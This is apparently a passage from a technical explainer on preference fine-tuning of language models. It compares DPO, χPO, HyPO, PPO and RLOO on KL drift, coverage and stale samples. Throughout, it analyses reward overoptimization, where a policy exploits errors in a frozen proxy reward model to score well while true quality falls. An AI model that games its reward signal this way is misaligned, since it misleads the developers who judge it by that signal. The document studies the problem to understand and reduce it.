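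A policy can improve even as the probability of preferred responses falls. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on those responses, so they start out about as probable as they can be, and almost any change to the policy makes them less probable. In the Pythia runs, win rate rose at first as their probability fell, and declined only after it had fallen further. The policy therefore needs to shift some probability towards unseen responses to improve, and the harm comes from shifting it towards the wrong ones.

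How the network generalizes determines which unseen responses become more likely, and it seems to favor simple features. In regressions of implicit reward on response length, length explained more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. It also explained more in runs that stayed close to the reference policy. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the curve of win rate against KL, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so length can't be the only feature involved.

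The paper also offers a token-by-token account, based on treating the model's score for each next token as an estimate Q of the reward still to come. The value of a partly written response is then

V = β log Σ exp(Q/β),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, including those that never follow this text in the dataset. V is therefore partly made up of guesses about unseen continuations. As β shrinks, V approaches the largest Q, so a single overestimate can dominate it. This would explain why weakly regularized runs go wrong sooner, but the experiments don't test it separately from the simpler explanation that a small β permits more drift.

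### Why the offline penalty weakens

Nguyen and colleagues explain why DPO can produce the bottom row of the table even though its derivation begins with a KL penalty. Near the reference policy, the DPO or IPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that rewards larger margins and one that penalizes squared margins. If the current policy generated the responses, the squared term's gradient is proportional to that of the KL divergence, so minimizing the term restrains drift as intended.

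If the reference policy generated the recorded responses, this equality fails as soon as the trained policy moves away from it. The squared term then pushes the log-ratios of those responses toward one another. If the responses have all become less likely by the same factor, every margin is zero and the term does not restrain the policy, even if the policy now generates something else entirely.

Nguyen and colleagues compared gradient directions in a problem with four possible responses. With strong regularization, the gradient of the squared term on offline data pointed in nearly the same direction as the true KL gradient. With weak regularization, the agreement fell quickly, and the two gradients could point in opposing directions.

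Online training deals with both problems by sampling from the current policy. In the three-response example, 32% of pairs drawn from the reference policy would compare y₃ with another response, and if the probability of y₃ rose to 0.5, half of all pairs would. A labeller would judge y₃ repeatedly as it became more common, and if it were a poor response, training could push its probability back down. A larger offline dataset would also contain y₃ in this example, but most of a real language model's possible responses are too improbable under the reference policy to appear in a dataset of feasible size. Those responses matter only if training makes them probable.

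The labeller in online training is normally the proxy, which has errors of its own. If it overrates y₃, online training will raise the probability of y₃ because of that high score, whereas offline training would raise it only by accident. Fresh samples let the proxy check rewards that offline training leaves unchecked, but the proxy can be wrong. This may be why online policies still overoptimize in Tang and colleagues' experiment, though with a higher win rate for the same drift.

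An explicit preference model may provide some of this benefit without continuous sampling. Iterative DPO alternates between generating new responses and training on them. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) attributes much of iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO to the preference model that labels those responses. An offline method that first trains such a model and then distils its judgements into the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO, with 42% less training time. The results measure benchmark quality, not quality at a given KL, so they don't show whether an explicit model also reduces overoptimization.

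### Reweighting the recorded pairs

Nguyen and colleagues address this with importance sampling, which weights each recorded pair by how much more likely the current policy has become to generate it. They prove that uncapped weights restore the link between the squared term and the KL gradient. The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the data and that both policies can produce the same set of responses.

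The second assumption holds in theory, since a language model usually gives every response some probability. But the result applies to an average over everything the reference could write, and a finite dataset contains almost none of it. Reweighting can't add the missing responses. In the bottom row of the table, the ratio is 0.01/0.4 for both y₁ and y₂, so the pair keeps only 1/1,600 of its original weight. Training almost stops, which limits further damage but doesn't move any probability back from y₃.

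This would explain why the reweighted policy stopped drifting on Reddit summaries. The benefit was smaller on other tasks. When the policies were trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted policy's answers to those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. Nguyen and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many language models, including GPT-4. The reweighted policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.3%, against 5.8% for DPO, with no error estimate. The reference policy did not write the UltraFeedback answers, so the weights no longer convert the data into samples from the current policy.

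### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong penalty for offline data because it grows too slowly. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization or χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO uses

z + log z,

and clips the resulting margin. This corresponds to adding a second penalty based on the average of z over the trained policy's responses, which is the chi-squared divergence up to constants. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1/1,000 has a KL of only 6.9 nats, but an average z of 1,000.

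If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its average absolute error on the trained policy's responses is at most ε times the square root of the average z. The chi-squared penalty therefore rises as the reward estimate becomes less trustworthy. The penalty also sharply limits how much any one response's probability can increase. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about e²⁰, or 485 million. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 21, up to a constant factor.

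Huang and colleagues show the difference between DPO and χPO in a small example, calculated here with ten comparisons and β = 0.1. The reference policy gives half its probability to a safe response with a reward of 0.5, 5% each to two rare responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the rest to another response with a reward of 0. The learner is given the information that one rare response is excellent, but not which one, and there is a fair chance that neither appears in the data. If the learner selects the wrong one, DPO puts 94% of its probability on that response, and its average true reward is 0.03, far below the reference policy's 0.30. χPO puts 26% on that response and 72% on the safe one, for an average of 0.36.

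χPO does better in this example because the example assumes an unlucky guess. If the guess were right, DPO would earn 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. If right and wrong guesses were equally likely, the two methods would average about the same, 0.50 for DPO and 0.49 for χPO.

The formal guarantee is that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover adequately. For a comparison policy π*, the shortfall shrinks like √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average z for π*. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, which may be very badly covered indeed. χPO's guarantee makes several assumptions:

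- The reference policy wrote the responses.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a guarantee of this kind.
- The model can represent the optimal policy, and implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for all responses, including unseen ones.

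χPO's loss still depends only on differences between recorded responses, so in the three-response example it is also identical for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Only the last assumption, the limit on implicit rewards, excludes policies that move nearly all probability to y₃. The practical algorithm clips the margins of recorded pairs, but this doesn't enforce the limit on responses outside the data.

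Huang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to compare χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the win rate of the final checkpoint, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
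| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the two methods are indistinguishable, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO does much better with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO collapses. χPO is therefore much less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, which is valuable when the validation loss doesn't reveal the damage. Its own win rate still fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. The comparison doesn't show that χPO gets more quality from the same drift, because the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies did stay closer to the reference.

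### Data written by other models

Both remedies rely on the reference policy having generated the responses in the dataset, but developers often train on answers from other, stronger models, whose probabilities they can't compute. The ratio π/π_ref then no longer measures how well the data cover a response. A response may have high probability under the reference policy but never occur in the dataset, and neither the chi-squared penalty nor the importance weights will reflect its absence.

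Barla and colleagues propose an ensemble for this case. They split the comparisons into separate subsets, train a DPO-style policy on each, and give every response roughly the lowest probability that any member assigns to it. If one member has drifted towards y₃ and another hasn't, the combined policy mostly avoids y₃. Trained on UltraFeedback, the ensemble beat the initial model in 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. χPO's win rates were 70.7% and 82.8%. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the comparison doesn't show how far each method falls afterwards. The ensemble's win rate did level off during training once it had enough members.

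The ensemble works only if its members make different mistakes. They share a starting model and an architecture, so they may well generalize in the same wrong direction, for instance towards longer answers, and then taking the minimum doesn't remove the error. Barla and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming a finite table with a separate entry for each prompt and response, which rules out generalization between responses. They list as an open problem a guarantee that covers both general model classes and data of unknown origin.

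## Why would fresh samples help if the preference data are the same?

The proxy adds no human information to the comparisons that the offline policy already learns from. By the data-processing inequality in information theory, no amount of computation on a set of data can add information about where the data came from. Fitting a proxy may lose some of the information in the comparisons, and scoring new responses with the proxy can't recover it.

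*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), a paper on the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning, sharpens the puzzle with a theorem. It proves that online training and DPO have exactly the same set of optimal policies, however poorly the comparisons cover the possible responses, if three conditions hold:

- The reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same reward functions.
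- Both methods find the exact optimum of their objectives.
- The policy that best fits the comparisons, among all conceivable policies, is one that the network can represent.

The proof uses the identity behind DPO, which says that the optimal policy for a reward function has that function as its implicit reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Online training finds the reward function that best explains the comparisons and then computes its optimal policy. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best explains the comparisons. If both methods search the same reward functions, they arrive at the same policy, and sampling adds computation without changing the result.

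In practice, online training usually does better, so at least one condition must fail. The proposed explanations differ mainly in which condition is said to fail.

### Six experiments on the cause of the gap

Tang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the data, the loss and the size of the policy.

An online policy sees a greater variety of responses than a fixed dataset contains, because the policy keeps changing during training. To test whether this variety explains the gap, researchers saved every pair from an online run together with its label. Training a new copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, with training statistics that agreed to about 0.1%. Losing even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply. When the researchers shuffled the same pairs for the replay mentioned earlier, most of the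 online advantage disappeared. On Chat Arena, however, training on the shuffled pairs came close to online performance.

Fully shuffling the preference pairs in a run of 4,000 updates moves a pair by about 1,300 updates on average, earlier as often as later. The policy may therefore train in its first few steps on two polished responses that it is still very unlikely to write, or near the end on two weak ones that it has almost stopped writing.

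Perhaps, then, offline training simply needs better responses. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. Training on these pairs for 20,000 steps barely raised the win rate above the starting model's. IPO's theory gives no hint of such a failure. If a policy µ wrote the dataset and could produce every possible response, the optimum would be

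π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( p(y ≻ µ) / τ ),

where p(y ≻ µ) is the chance that y beats a response from µ. The factor π_ref keeps the optimum near the starting model, so it need not match the strong policy, but it should improve on the start by more than this. Tang and colleagues suspect that the strong policy writes too narrow a range of responses for the formula to apply. Its pairs settle the relative probability of responses that the starting model almost never writes, and say little about the ones it does write.

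Tang and colleagues also measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward ranks pairs. On the original comparisons, offline policies agreed with the gold model's labels 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies scored slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Each figure comes from 256 pairs, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the online policies' rankings may have been no different from chance. Among the offline runs, more accurate policies did not win noticeably more often. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that online training has no fixed classification task. As soon as the policy starts to favour the winning responses in one batch, it writes different responses, so the next batch has different pairs to rank.

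The proxy classified pairs from the online run more accurately than either kind of policy did, but its accuracy fell as the run went on and the responses moved away from those it was trained on. This decline is direct evidence that a proxy can become outdated during training, and it probably explains some of the fall in gold win rate at high KL.

The outcome of the shuffle depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of each pair's winner, the policy trained on shuffled pairs closely matched the online curve over the range of KL it reached. This is likely because imitation directly raises the probability of a recorded response, whatever the current policy is. IPO controls only the relative probability of the two responses, so a policy can satisfy it while moving probability to other responses. Shuffled pairs still cannot replace online training in practice, because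 an online run has to produce them first.

Larger policies also depended less on the order of the pairs. Tang and colleagues measured each method's best performance as the 90th percentile of its win rates. As policy size increased from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, policies trained on the shuffled data closed much of the gap with online training on two of three tasks. Those trained on the original offline data closed it more slowly. The proxy stayed the same size, so its errors may have held back the online policies while the others caught up.

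Finally, they varied which policies wrote the offline pairs. Pairs with one response from step 800 of the online run and one from step 4,000 did poorly, even though the two responses differed clearly in quality. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from step 800 did better, about as well as the original dataset, whose responses already resembled the starting model's. Offline training therefore worked best on pairs that were nearly on-policy when it began. But none of the new datasets clearly beat the original, so the experiment shows how to avoid making offline training worse and gives little evidence of a way to close the gap.

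### Coverage and the control of drift

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) drop the first condition of the equivalence theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*. Developers usually clip or normalize the proxy's scores, which keeps them between some −R and R. An implicit reward is unbounded, because β log(π/π_ref) can grow indefinitely as π_ref approaches zero.

In their analysis, the data have global coverage if, for every possible policy π, the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) stays below some constant C over all prompts and responses. Local coverage is weaker because it requires this bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

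Both guarantees assume that the reference policy wrote the responses and that the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on them. The trained policy's true reward, minus the KL penalty, then falls short of the best possible by at most about C√ε. For DPO, C is the global coverage constant, and DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. For reinforcement learning against a bounded reward model, C is the local coverage constant, which is never larger than the global one.

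A version of their counterexample shows why. Suppose the reference policy writes y₁ half the time, y₂ the other half, and never y₃, and both y₁ and y₂ have a true reward of zero. With β = 0.1, DPO learns an implicit reward of −0.01 for both, a tiny error. Each probability is then e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its reference value, and the missing 9.5% has to go to y₃. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because that policy gives y₃ zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but if y₃ had a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence would still be about 11 nats.

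Reinforcement learning limits this kind of drift because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The optimal policy can't score worse on the penalized proxy reward than the reference does, and the reference pays no penalty. So β times the KL divergence is at most the difference in average proxy reward, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. That leaves plenty of room for overoptimization.

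The constants are a weakness of the theory. If there are 10²³⁵ possible summaries, the global constant is at least 10²³⁵, so the guarantee for DPO is useless for any real model. The local constant may not be small either, as Song and colleagues point out, because a response can become far more probable without adding much KL. A policy 10 nats from its reference could produce one response a tenth of the time after making it about 10⁴³ times more probable. The guarantee for online training is informative only if this doesn't happen, which the theorem assumes.

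If fresh samples help by controlling drift, they should help even when nobody labels them. Song and colleagues tested this prediction with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains with ordinary DPO on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the current policy. The table shows results for Pythia models on Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

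| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and drifted less, which is good evidence that unlabelled fresh samples are useful, but it doesn't show that they improve quality at a given KL. If the DPO runs had already drifted past their peak quality, drifting less along the same curve would also have raised the win rate. HyPO also remained below PPO, and Song and colleagues accept that online training may do more than control drift. They suggest that a learned reward function may also generalize better.

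### A reward that is easier to learn than a policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* develops that last possibility. It argues that the gap arises because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model fitted to limited comparisons is likely to find a fairly simple reward that explains them. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for this reward. DPO instead searches all the policies its network can represent, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards. The paper proves that, if the policy network can represent every policy that is optimal for a simple reward, the two-stage method is equivalent to fitting the comparisons directly while considering only those policies.

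In the main experiment, a Pythia model was trained with DPO on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the online arm, the starting model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model of the same size ranked them, and the best and worst were paired for training with the same DPO loss. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
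|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, second pass | 52.2% | Not given |
| Online DPO on the starting model's summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO on the offline policy's summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The word "online" is misleading here. The starting model wrote all the summaries for its arm in a single round, so they became steadily staler during training, as any offline dataset does. This is close to the arm missing from Tang and colleagues' main comparison, in which a policy trains on its starting model's responses with the proxy's labels. It beat training on the human comparisons by about 6 points at both sizes. Part of what people call the online advantage must therefore come from the proxy's labels, or from the strong contrast between the best and worst of 25 summaries, and doesn't need fresh samples at all. (The paper reports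 no KL for these runs.)

The experimenters used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, aiming to show that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a larger one brought no clear benefit. But Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models mainly reduce the damage at high drift, and this test never reaches high drift because best-of-25 sampling has a KL of only about 2.3 nats.

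If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. In the first of the paper's two tests, which used two-word summaries, another round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second test scores a summary by its overlap with a hidden human-written one. Judging it properly requires the hidden summary, and anyone who has that can copy it. On this task, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

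Both results fit the prediction, but they fit other explanations too. With 50,000 tokens there are only 2.5 billion possible two-word summaries, far fewer than 10²³⁵, so coverage also improves greatly. And a proxy with no access to the hidden summaries must measure overlap with them poorly, so it was unlikely to improve the policy.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards generalize worse than explicit reward models trained with the same data, loss and language model, especially on unfamiliar responses. But they present evidence against the claim that this happens because an implicit reward model must also be able to generate responses. If they are right, an explicit proxy would still have an advantage, but the reason would not be that judging is easier than writing.

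### Models that can't represent the ideal

The equivalence theorem also requires that the policy network can represent the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when it can't, or when the reward model can't represent the true reward. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and measures performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

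| Can represent the true reward? | Can represent the ideal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both models cover the same rewards | RLHF and DPO are equal, and online DPO sometimes beats both |
| No | No, and one model covers more than the other | Either can win |

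If the reward model is good and the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO may find a worse one that fits the comparisons. Online DPO doesn't always fix this. If the reward model is the weak part, using it loses information that DPO would have kept.

In the case where online DPO beats both methods, Shi and colleagues' online DPO receives labels from the true preferences on every new pair. These labels give it new information about what people want, which a run against a frozen proxy does not get.

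They also consider limited data. In their example, the policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can learn this sparse pattern from n comparisons with an error of about √(k log d / n). But the best probability for the first token depends on everything that might follow it, so the policy must learn a function of all d features, and its error is at least of the order of d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, the errors are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Beyond roughly a million comparisons, these bounds no longer show that the reward model has the smaller error, although a reward estimator that is much harder to compute would keep its advantage. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed implicit ones as data became scarcer.

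This example makes the generation–verification account precise, because the reward is easier to learn than the policy. But this is again an advantage of the reward model, and fresh samples only help the policy use it.

### How far away the good responses are

No real training run reaches an exact optimum, so how fast a policy approaches one also matters. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and on language models. They found that fresh samples from the current policy generally help when the reference policy rarely writes high-reward responses. If it already writes them often, imitating good responses from a fixed dataset can be enough.

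Suppose the best kind of answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. A dataset of 100,000 pairs from that policy will probably contain no example of it. An online policy can reach such answers in stages. Training first raises the probability of slightly better answers, and sampling from the updated policy then produces some that are better still. Each step requires only that the next improvement be reasonably likely under the current policy.

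Tajwar and colleagues also find that it helps to push down the probability of bad responses, which DPO and reinforcement learning do but imitation does not. They describe on-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses as mode-seeking, meaning that they can quickly concentrate the policy's probability on a few high-reward responses. Imitation is mode-covering, meaning that it pushes up the probability of all the good responses at once, and the policy moves more slowly towards any one of them.

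*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about progress in stages. If one batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy moves close enough to the ideal policy to be sure of covering it better than the initial policy might. The next batch of the same size is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. To reach an error of δ, online DPO needs about C log(1/δ) comparisons, where C measures how poorly a policy at the starting distance could cover the ideal. In the worst case, any method that uses only the starting policy's responses needs about C/δ². At δ = 0.01, these are roughly 5C and 10,000C comparisons, ignoring other factors.

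The proof covers a simplified class of policies with Bradley–Terry preferences, and it assumes that someone labels each new batch according to the true preferences. If a frozen proxy labeled the batches instead, then by the same argument the policy would presumably reach the proxy's optimum quickly and inherit the proxy's errors.

### Less exploitation, or only faster learning?

The accounts therefore make different predictions about a run against a fixed, imperfect proxy.

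| Account | What gives online training its advantage | Prediction with a frozen proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (Song and colleagues) | A KL penalty measured on the current policy's responses, with bounded rewards | Less accidental drift into responses that the data don't cover, so less exploitation |
| Generation–verification gap (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*) | A simple reward model that rules out many bad policies | Less error than an implicit reward, but no special benefit from freshness |
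| Misspecified models (Shi and colleagues) | A reward model that represents the truth better than the policy does | More or less exploitation, depending on which model is weaker |
| Distance to good responses (Tajwar and colleagues) | Faster movement of probability towards high rewards | Faster learning |
| Improving coverage (Kim and colleagues) | More informative comparisons after each update | Faster learning |

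Faster learning could even make exploitation worse at a given training step. The responses that are hardest to reach from the reference policy also have the fewest comparisons in the proxy's training data. If the proxy wrongly gives these responses its highest scores, a method that moves probability efficiently will reach them sooner.

Tang and colleagues' experiments partly distinguish between the accounts. The shuffled replay is hard to reconcile with the generation–verification account, because the shuffled pairs kept the proxy's labels and still lost most of the advantage. It fits Song and colleagues' theory better. The final online policy wrote about one pair in 4,000, so a response can be at most about 4,000 times rarer in the saved data than in that policy's own output. The data therefore cover that policy, but DPO needs more than coverage of one good policy. The theory also fits the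 finding that training failed on a strong policy's pairs, which cover very little besides that policy, and worked better on pairs near the starting model. It doesn't explain why shuffled data worked so well for the imitation loss, since its negative results concern only contrastive losses.

Tajwar and colleagues' explanation fits the Chat Arena results, where imitating recorded winners worked about as well as online training. Perhaps the reference policy already produced good answers to those prompts fairly often. But they also expect contrastive losses to help when the data are far from the reference policy. The strong policy's pairs were far from it, yet IPO, a contrastive loss, learned almost nothing from them.

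The results with larger policies partly support Shi and colleagues, since a bigger network should represent the ideal policy more closely and so lose less by training on a fixed set of pairs. The slower progress on the original offline data suggests that limited capacity was only part of the problem.

The classification results are evidence against treating the online policy as the proxy's optimum. At that optimum, the policy's implicit reward would rank pairs much as the proxy does. The proxies ranked most of the original comparisons correctly, but the online policies did no better than chance, and Tang and colleagues found that these policies couldn't reliably rank their own samples either. Real online runs evidently stop far from the proxy's optimum, so the path a policy takes during training matters at least as much as the optimum of its objective.

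## What happens when the samples are a few updates old?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between fresh samples and a fixed dataset. Large training systems often do something in between, letting samples age by a few updates to save time. If slightly old samples caused more exploitation of the proxy for the same drift, saving time this way would have a drawback that is easy to miss.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by varying the staleness of the samples and keeping the rest of the run the same.

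### Setting the age of a sample

The experiments used the Reddit summarization task, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model that relabelled the human comparisons. The policy and the proxy were both 410-million-parameter Pythia models that started from the same supervised checkpoint, and the proxy stayed fixed during the run. Each run took 256 updates on mini-batches of 512 samples, about 131,000 samples in total. The experiments measured true quality as the share of the policy's summaries that the gold model scored above human-written ones. The supervised model's share was 25.4%. They measured drift as the supervised model's perplexity on the policy's summaries.

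The policy generates N mini-batches at once, and training then takes one step on each. Before the k-th update, the policy has changed k − 1 times, so the samples are k − 1 updates old. After N updates, the policy generates N new mini-batches and the cycle repeats.

| N | Rounds of generation per run | Oldest sample, in updates | Average staleness, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
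| 2 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 63 | 31.5 |

This design avoids several problems of the online–offline comparisons. Every run takes the same number of steps on the same number of samples, uses each sample once, and gets its scores from the same proxy. At N = 64, the policy spends the first quarter of the run training only on summaries written by the supervised model it started from and scored by the proxy, a condition missing from the main comparison by Tang and colleagues.

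### The same curve at a lower speed

With PPO, the win rate at the end of the run fell roughly logarithmically as N rose. It was therefore similar for N = 1 and N = 2, and dropped substantially only when N was large.

The runs for every N followed about the same curve of win rate against perplexity, so staleness slowed progress without visibly worsening the trade-off. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that OpenAI saw a similar slowdown from stale data when it trained agents to play the video game Dota 2. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason, also reports slower early progress when the system accepts older samples.

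PPO's clip, which limits movement away from the policy that wrote the samples, may explain the slowdown. With N = 64, training reaches the last mini-batch after 63 steps. Those steps will already have raised the probability of many tokens that are common in good summaries, so some tokens in the last mini-batch are past the limit before training has used them, and they add nothing to the update. Late mini-batches would then move the policy less, but not in a worse direction, which fits the single curve. However, the experiments don't isolate the clip's effect.

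The N = 64 run evidently didn't drift visibly further than the others for the same win rate, even though its KL penalty may have had no effect for the first 64 updates. PPO code usually computes the penalty for a response when the policy writes it. If this code did the same, the penalty was zero during those updates, because the supervised model wrote the summaries and its log-ratio to itself is zero. Perhaps the clip restrained the policy well enough, or perhaps the drift was still too small for the penalty to matter.

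### How much a shared curve can show

The PPO runs mostly cover the rising part of the curve. The freshest run moved furthest along it and had the highest win rate, so the stale runs were at earlier points, where more optimization still helped. Overoptimization in the strict sense begins after the peak, where the experiment has few points. Staleness could make the decline start sooner or go faster without changing the rise, and these runs would hardly show it.

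The runs were also short. Tang and colleagues trained their online policies for about sixteen times as many updates (4,000), although on much smaller batches. A 410-million-parameter policy is also tiny by current standards. The curves have no error estimates, so small differences between them could be noise.

Using perplexity instead of KL divergence is another weakness. Perplexity measures how improbable the responses are under the reference model, but KL also subtracts the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. Suppose two policies write equally long summaries with an average negative log-probability of 40 nats under the reference model, but one policy has an entropy of 35 nats and the other 30. They have the same perplexity, yet their KL divergences are 5 and 10 nats. If training on stale samples narrows the policy's output more or less than training on fresh ones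 does, curves that coincide when perplexity is the measure could separate when KL is used.

The absolute perplexities are also oddly low. The supervised model starts at 1.075, or an average token probability of about 93%. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) use the same set-up in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* and quote the on-policy PPO run at a perplexity of 1.14, or about 88%, with a win rate of 86%. Free text is rarely this predictable, so these figures are hard to convert into nats or place on another experiment's KL axis.

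Still, the perplexity axis can reveal a worse trade-off if it is large enough. In the same paper, taking several steps on each mini-batch and training on the best and worst of four samples both led to more drift for the same win rate. But those tests used online DPO, and the claim of a single curve concerns PPO.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also do not report the proxy reward for these experiments. Runs on the same curve of gold reward against drift could still differ in proxy reward, and one would then have a wider proxy–gold gap. That difference would matter to a developer who watches only the proxy.

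### Which losses tolerate old samples

The next experiment compared PPO with three other objectives at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16: online DPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and best-of-2 fine-tuning. For both RLOO and best-of-2 fine-tuning, the policy writes two responses to each prompt. RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, rates each response by how much its proxy score exceeds the other's. Best-of-2 fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the response with the higher score.

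PPO did best with perfectly fresh samples, but its performance and RLOO's dropped sharply as N rose. Online DPO kept far more of its performance. It reached a higher win rate at lower drift with N = 4 and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

RLOO needed a correction to learn from old samples at all. Its usual update for a response y₁ is

A · ∇ log π(y₁), with A = r(y₁) − r(y₂),

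where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. This estimates the right direction only if the current policy wrote the responses. Earlier work had suggested replacing log π(y₁) with log( π(y₁)/π_old(y₁) ), but π_old is frozen, so it vanishes from the gradient and the update stays the same. The corrected version uses the ratio without the logarithm, which gives

( π(y₁)/π_old(y₁) ) · A · ∇ log π(y₁).

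If the policy has become half as likely to write y₁ since generating it, the response counts half as much. The corrected version also clips the ratio, as PPO does. At N = 16, the uncorrected version's win rate fell to zero, below the supervised model's 25%, while the corrected version still learned. Slower progress along a shared curve can't make a policy worse than it was at the start. So whether staleness only slows training depends on the loss, and we can't assume that PPO's result holds for methods without the correction.

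Why does online DPO cope so well? Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that it helps to contrast a good response with a bad one, since best-of-2 fine-tuning also sees two responses per prompt but did not keep its performance. Yet RLOO with two responses is also contrastive. Adding its updates for y₁ and y₂ gives a push proportional to

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) · ∇[ log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) ],

which raises one response and lowers the other, just as DPO does. The two losses differ in when they stop. DPO pushes less on a pair once the policy's margin for it is large, so if the policy has already learned a lesson from early mini-batches, later pairs that teach the same lesson have little effect. Uncorrected RLOO keeps pushing with the same force however far the policy has already moved. This self-limiting behaviour may matter more than the contrast, although nobody has tested the two separately.

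Best-of-2 fine-tuning has a more obvious handicap, because each round of generation can move the policy only a limited distance. Even if the policy imitated the winners perfectly, the first round would produce a best-of-2 version of the old policy, and the second a best-of-4 version. The four rounds of a run with N = 64 would give at most best-of-16, a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats. With N = 16 the limit is far too high for the policy to reach, so it can't explain the whole result. The comparison is also not quite even, because best-of-2 fine-tuning used a third of the other methods' learning rate to prevent overfitting.

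Best-of-2 fails in the N-mini-batch design, where the samples always come from the policy's own past, so imitating them holds the policy close to its earlier behavior. In the shuffled replay, Tang and colleagues found that imitating winners tolerated old data, while IPO did not. Unlike the N-mini-batch samples, their shuffled data came from every stage of an online run, so early in training the policy could imitate summaries from much stronger policies.

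### A larger policy or a larger proxy

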